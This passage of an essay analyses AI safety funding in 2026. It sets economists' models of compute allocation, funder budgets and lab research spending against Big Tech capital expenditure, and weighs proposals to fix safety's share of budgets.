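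Two papers by the economist Li Gan combine these dangers in a model of an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. The value of delay depends on how quickly safety research lowers that hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan bases the paper's example on judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development takes 18 months at full speed.

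In that example, safety knowledge has to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings, to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1 percent. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The company needs 18 months at full speed and can delay by a year without losing its lead, which gives it at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep the risk below the ceiling and preserve the company's lead.

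Delay has another advantage in the model because computing power doubles every six months. A company that starts a year late has four times as much, so it can repeat the full-speed path of capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one case, learning first and developing later lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers get 13 percent less value from the company's services over five years.

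*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares giving safety research computing power from capability research with giving it computing power from customers. Capability research starts with 50 percent of computing power, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent. Moving one percentage point from capability to safety research cuts computing power for capability research by 2 percent and increases it for safety research by 20 percent. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so the cut slows AI development by only about 1 percent. Most of the immediate benefit therefore comes from the extra safety research rather than the slowdown.

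Taking computing power from customers gives the same increase without slowing AI development. Gan finds that doing this early in the period, with a limit on how much service customers can lose, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. This is within one percentage point of the best tested policy that also cuts capability research. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent.

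Slowing capability research becomes the less harmful way to free computing power when customers can lose more service, or when capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may not have been capability research, but if most of it was, the company could increase safety research with less harm to its customers by slowing capability research than by taking computing power from them.

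## AI safety and AI industry budgets in 2026

The forum's figures of $1 million for safety research and $10 billion for general AI research were only examples, and real safety budgets are far larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform updated on November 1, lists 13 funders that gave about $0.57 billion in 2025. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, a rise of about $1.29 billion, or 227 percent.

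| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate; by June it was finalizing over $130 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes |
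| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | A plan; it had over $60 million by August |
| Eight others | $67 million | $202 million | Mostly estimates and running totals |

The total includes some money twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this hardly affects the total. Coefficient's $1 billion is a bigger problem for comparison with the 2025 figure, because it covers catastrophic risks in general, while the 2025 figure includes only published grants from two funds.

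Coefficient's known grants for 2026 come to about $527 million. Its public database shows $287 million, and it has announced another $160 million for an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Using this figure and counting only $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation lowers the 2026 total to about $1.26 billion and the rise to about $0.69 billion, which still means that safety giving has more than doubled. This is a low estimate because the year isn't over and Coefficient publishes some grants late.

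### One percent of capital spending

In January, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of at least $640 billion in 2026, meaning money for long-lasting things such as buildings and computer chips. By the spring their plans had reached about $725 billion, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October total at $720 billion to $740 billion. One percent of $725 billion is $7.25 billion, or 5.6 times the expected rise in safety giving.

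The actual changes in the two budgets in 2026 also compare differently in dollars and in percentages. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That increase of about $96 billion is 75 times the expected rise in safety giving for the whole year, but safety giving grew much faster in percentage terms.

If the same value function applies to both budgets, then with linear returns a one percent cut in capital spending is worth 5.6 times as much as the rise in safety giving. With square-root returns, the rise is worth 4.5 times as much as the cut, and with logarithmic returns, 118 times as much. The two are worth the same when value is proportional to spending raised to the power of about 0.73, compared with 0.69 in the forum example. The real figures therefore hardly change the disagreement, provided that capital spending is a fair stand-in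 for AI research.

A one percent cut would also be hard to notice, so campaigners who asked for one would struggle to prove that they had achieved it. The companies' October range is $20 billion wide, almost three times the size of the cut. Between July and October, Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of the four companies' total, because outside suppliers were late with new capacity. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

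### What laboratories spend on research

Capital spending is a poor measure of AI research. Data centers also serve customers, run search engines and place advertisements, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Chips bought this year will last for several years. The total leaves out researchers' salaries, and some of the chips may run safety experiments. Adding the AI laboratories' computing bills would count some equipment twice, because the laboratories rent much of their computing power from these companies.

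Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $11.9 billion a year on these uses, and one percent of that is about $119 million.

On these figures, the rise in safety giving is about 11 times as large as a one percent cut in Anthropic's research computing. If ten laboratories each spent as much as Anthropic, one percent of their combined budget would be about $1.2 billion, still slightly less than the rise. The increase in safety giving is then larger in both dollars and percentage terms, so the two measures no longer conflict as they did in the forum example. They conflict again if the rise is really only $0.69 billion, or if salaries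 and other costs double the research total.

Donations don't include the safety work that laboratories do themselves. Tom's Hardware's breakdown doesn't separate safety research from other research, but *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives an idea of how large such costs can be. If a company with Anthropic's research bill added 20 percent for monitoring, it would pay about $2.4 billion a year, more than all 13 funders expect to give. OpenAI's actual cost could be very different, because the overhead may apply to only part of its computing. Monitoring is also more like the inspections described earlier than like research, so the absolute amount spent on it matters more than the proportional change.

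Counting laboratories' internal safety research lowers the percentages, as counting academic work did in the forum example. If laboratories did $2 billion of this research in each year, the total would rise from $2.57 billion to $3.85 billion, an increase of 50 percent instead of 227 percent. With logarithmic returns, the increase would be worth 0.41 instead of 1.19.

Counting published papers gives another estimate of safety's share. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), Georgetown University researchers found that safety accounted for about 2 percent of AI research. The share was 5 percent among American papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent among Chinese papers. By comparison, expected safety giving in 2026 equals about 0.26 percent of the four companies' capital spending. The Georgetown team used a broad definition of safety that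 includes problems such as bias, and a paper may cost thousands of dollars or millions. Companies have also published less since ChatGPT came out, so the 2 percent figure is a poor guide to their present work.

### Cutting, redirecting and adding

The companies could cut their spending by one percent, or $7.25 billion, and return the money to shareholders. They could instead redirect it to safety research, or a donor could give the same sum to safety while the companies spend as much as before. The next table shows the value of each option at equal weights, with amounts in millions of dollars and a safety budget of $1.85 billion.

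| Option | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut $7.25 billion of capital spending | 7,250 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| Add $7.25 billion to safety | 7,250 | 52.4 | 1.59 |
| Redirect $7.25 billion to safety | 14,500 | 56.6 | 1.60 |

Redirecting the money would make the safety budget nearly five times as large. This increase is larger than the expected rise in giving, both in dollars ($7.25 billion against $1.29 billion) and as a percentage (391 percent against 227 percent). If researchers can spend the money well, anyone who wants more safety research and less general AI research should therefore prefer the redirection to the rise in giving on either measure.

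Where the money comes from matters much less when returns diminish. The cut to the AI industry's budget accounts for half of the value of moving $7.25 billion from the industry to AI safety with linear returns, but less than 8 percent with square-root returns and less than 1 percent with logarithmic returns. An advocate who believes in diminishing returns therefore has little reason to prefer this redirection to a donation of the same size from someone else. Linear returns would justify up to twice as much effort for the redirection as for the donation.

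Companies can also redirect computing power instead of money. Nvidia, for example, has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This costs a chipmaker less than cash would, but it can't pay researchers' salaries. It also doesn't reduce the world's supply of chips, so capability research shrinks only if it would otherwise have used those chips.

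Industry money may also compromise its recipients. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient and its main donors invest in some AI companies but by default give the shares to a malaria charity, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. A watchdog that gets four fifths of its budget from one company would find it hard to publish damaging results about that company, even if the contract allowed it. An industry-wide fund with independent managers would reduce this problem.

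Redirected money is not always easy to distinguish from new money. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its expected $250 million for safety comes from the growth of an AI company. If a slowdown reduced the value of that stake, it might reduce safety giving too.

### Proposals to fix safety's share

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on research computing would be about $2 billion for the first half of 2026, more than all 13 funders expect to give in the whole year.

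In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share.

OpenAI's pledge was 20 percent of a fixed starting amount, which made it a promise of an absolute quantity. Even if OpenAI had kept it, that quantity would have been a smaller proportion of the total every year. Anthropic's accounts show how quickly such a proportion can fall. Its computing bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Twenty percent of the earlier bill is $466 million, which is 5.2 percent of the later one.

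A safety budget set as a share of each year's spending grows as spending grows. In the race against a deadline, where the outcome depends on the ratio of safety research to capability research, a one-third share holds that ratio at 1 to 2 however fast the budgets grow. But if a company slows down, its safety research shrinks too. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow or require a company that cut its total research budget by 10 percent to keep its safety budget unchanged.

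Any fixed share also depends on what counts as safety. Monitoring that adds 20 percent to a computing bill makes up 16.7 percent of the new total. A company with a 20 percent target could therefore nearly meet it by classifying its monitoring as safety work, without starting any new research. It could also relabel product reliability work that it would have done anyway. Even the Georgetown team, which had no financial stake in the answer, had to judge which papers counted as safety research.

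If the purpose is to pay for inspections, it might be better to fix the amount of testing for each new model, so that the budget rises with the number of models instead of the cost of training them. Setting the budget as a share of spending makes more sense for research that has to keep up with AI development.

### Who can move one percent

A laboratory can shift its own resources faster than anyone else can. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28. The pause lasted 3.8 percent of a year, but that is not the share of a year's progress OpenAI lost, because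 the pause covered only part of its research and did not stop its competitors.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work. If each costs $1 million a year, the move was worth $150 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of what Anthropic spends on research computing. The company also told investors that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

 

That delay came while Anthropic was racing to meet growing demand for its models (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Lack of money was not the obstacle. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). One percent of that is $1.31 billion, about as much as the whole expected rise in safety giving.

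Cutting a computing budget is much harder than redirecting it. Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of computing over the coming decade, and Tom's Hardware found that it can't easily leave most of the contracts. One large exception is a contract with SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it leaves their machines idle. Moving one percent of the computing to safety research adds nothing to the bill, although it may delay a product or a new model.

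Few people need to agree to such a change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated public purpose. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily stop Anthropic from spending more on safety.

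Competition is a stronger constraint. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its current models help build the next ones. Anthropic probably wouldn't lose its lead by shifting one percent of its research budget, but it might by shifting a third.

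An industry norm could spread the cost among rivals, and a law could require all of them to pay it. A one percent levy on the four companies' capital spending would raise $7.25 billion without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. But so far, outside pressure has mainly led to more inspection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four independent evaluators access to its internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. California has also sued the company, accusing it of putting growth before safety. Neither the agreement nor the lawsuit requires OpenAI to spend a particular amount.

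Investors might even welcome a spending cut. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after it reported slower growth in advertising and kept its spending plan. But investors who want lower spending would rather have the money back than see it go to safety research, so they would oppose redirecting it.

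### How much more money safety research can use

In the online debate about slowing AI, one participant argued that $1 billion "well-spent" on safety clearly does more good than taking $1 billion away from semiconductors. The same person warned that spending it well is hard, because a few people often drive progress in a field, and a sudden increase in funding can attract others who produce worthless work or mislead the funders.

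How much of a donation to AI safety must be well spent depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a donor adds $1 billion to the $1.85 billion safety budget, and the alternative is to cut $1 billion from the four companies' capital spending, much of which buys chips. With linear returns and equal weights, every dollar must be well spent for the donation to do as much good as the cut. With square-root returns, only about 5 percent must be well spent, and with logarithmic returns, about 0.3 percent. These thresholds hold only if the rest is merely wasted. If it funds research that makes dangerous systems look safe, the donation could do harm.

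Funders already struggle to distribute the money they have. The 13 on Manifund's list employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, so each staff member is responsible for about $13 million in 2026. With another $7.25 billion and the same staff, that would rise to $65 million. One former grantmaker estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people investigate and recommend grants, and said that promising proposals were delayed or went unfunded because nobody had time to assess them.

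The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, spread over 115 grants. The head of the organization that runs the process said that it had caused confusion and delayed decisions, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go through. The larger total may not have caused these problems. At the same average of about $550,000 a grant, distributing $7.25 billion would require about 13,000 grants.

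Some good small projects also lack funding. A new program called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and divided its $1 million among 33 projects. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 funded projects were among those, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, which is about one four-thousandth of $7.25 billion.

Funders would need much larger organizations to spend billions. Coefficient is trying to create some through Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new safety organizations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Redwood's grant is at least $35 million a year, and $7.25 billion would support about 200 organizations at that level for a year. Funders would probably have more trouble finding 200 capable leadership teams than finding the money.

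Computing power can absorb large sums much faster. The $7.25 billion would pay for only about ten weeks of Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI at full delivery. Safety researchers could use some of that capacity to test more models or repeat experiments at a larger scale. They would still need people to design the experiments, and access to the most capable models, which the laboratories control. Laboratories are therefore better placed than charities to use a sudden increase in computing, but charities can more easily fund work that laboratories would not want to publish.

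A funder who doubts that the field can use so much at once can promise the money now and pay it out over several years. If safety organizations can double their spending every year without much loss of quality, they need about 2.3 years to grow from $1.85 billion to $9.1 billion. That pace would be sensible if dangerous AI is ten years away. If it is three years away, most of the money would arrive too late for long projects, and funders would have to accept more waste to spend it sooner.
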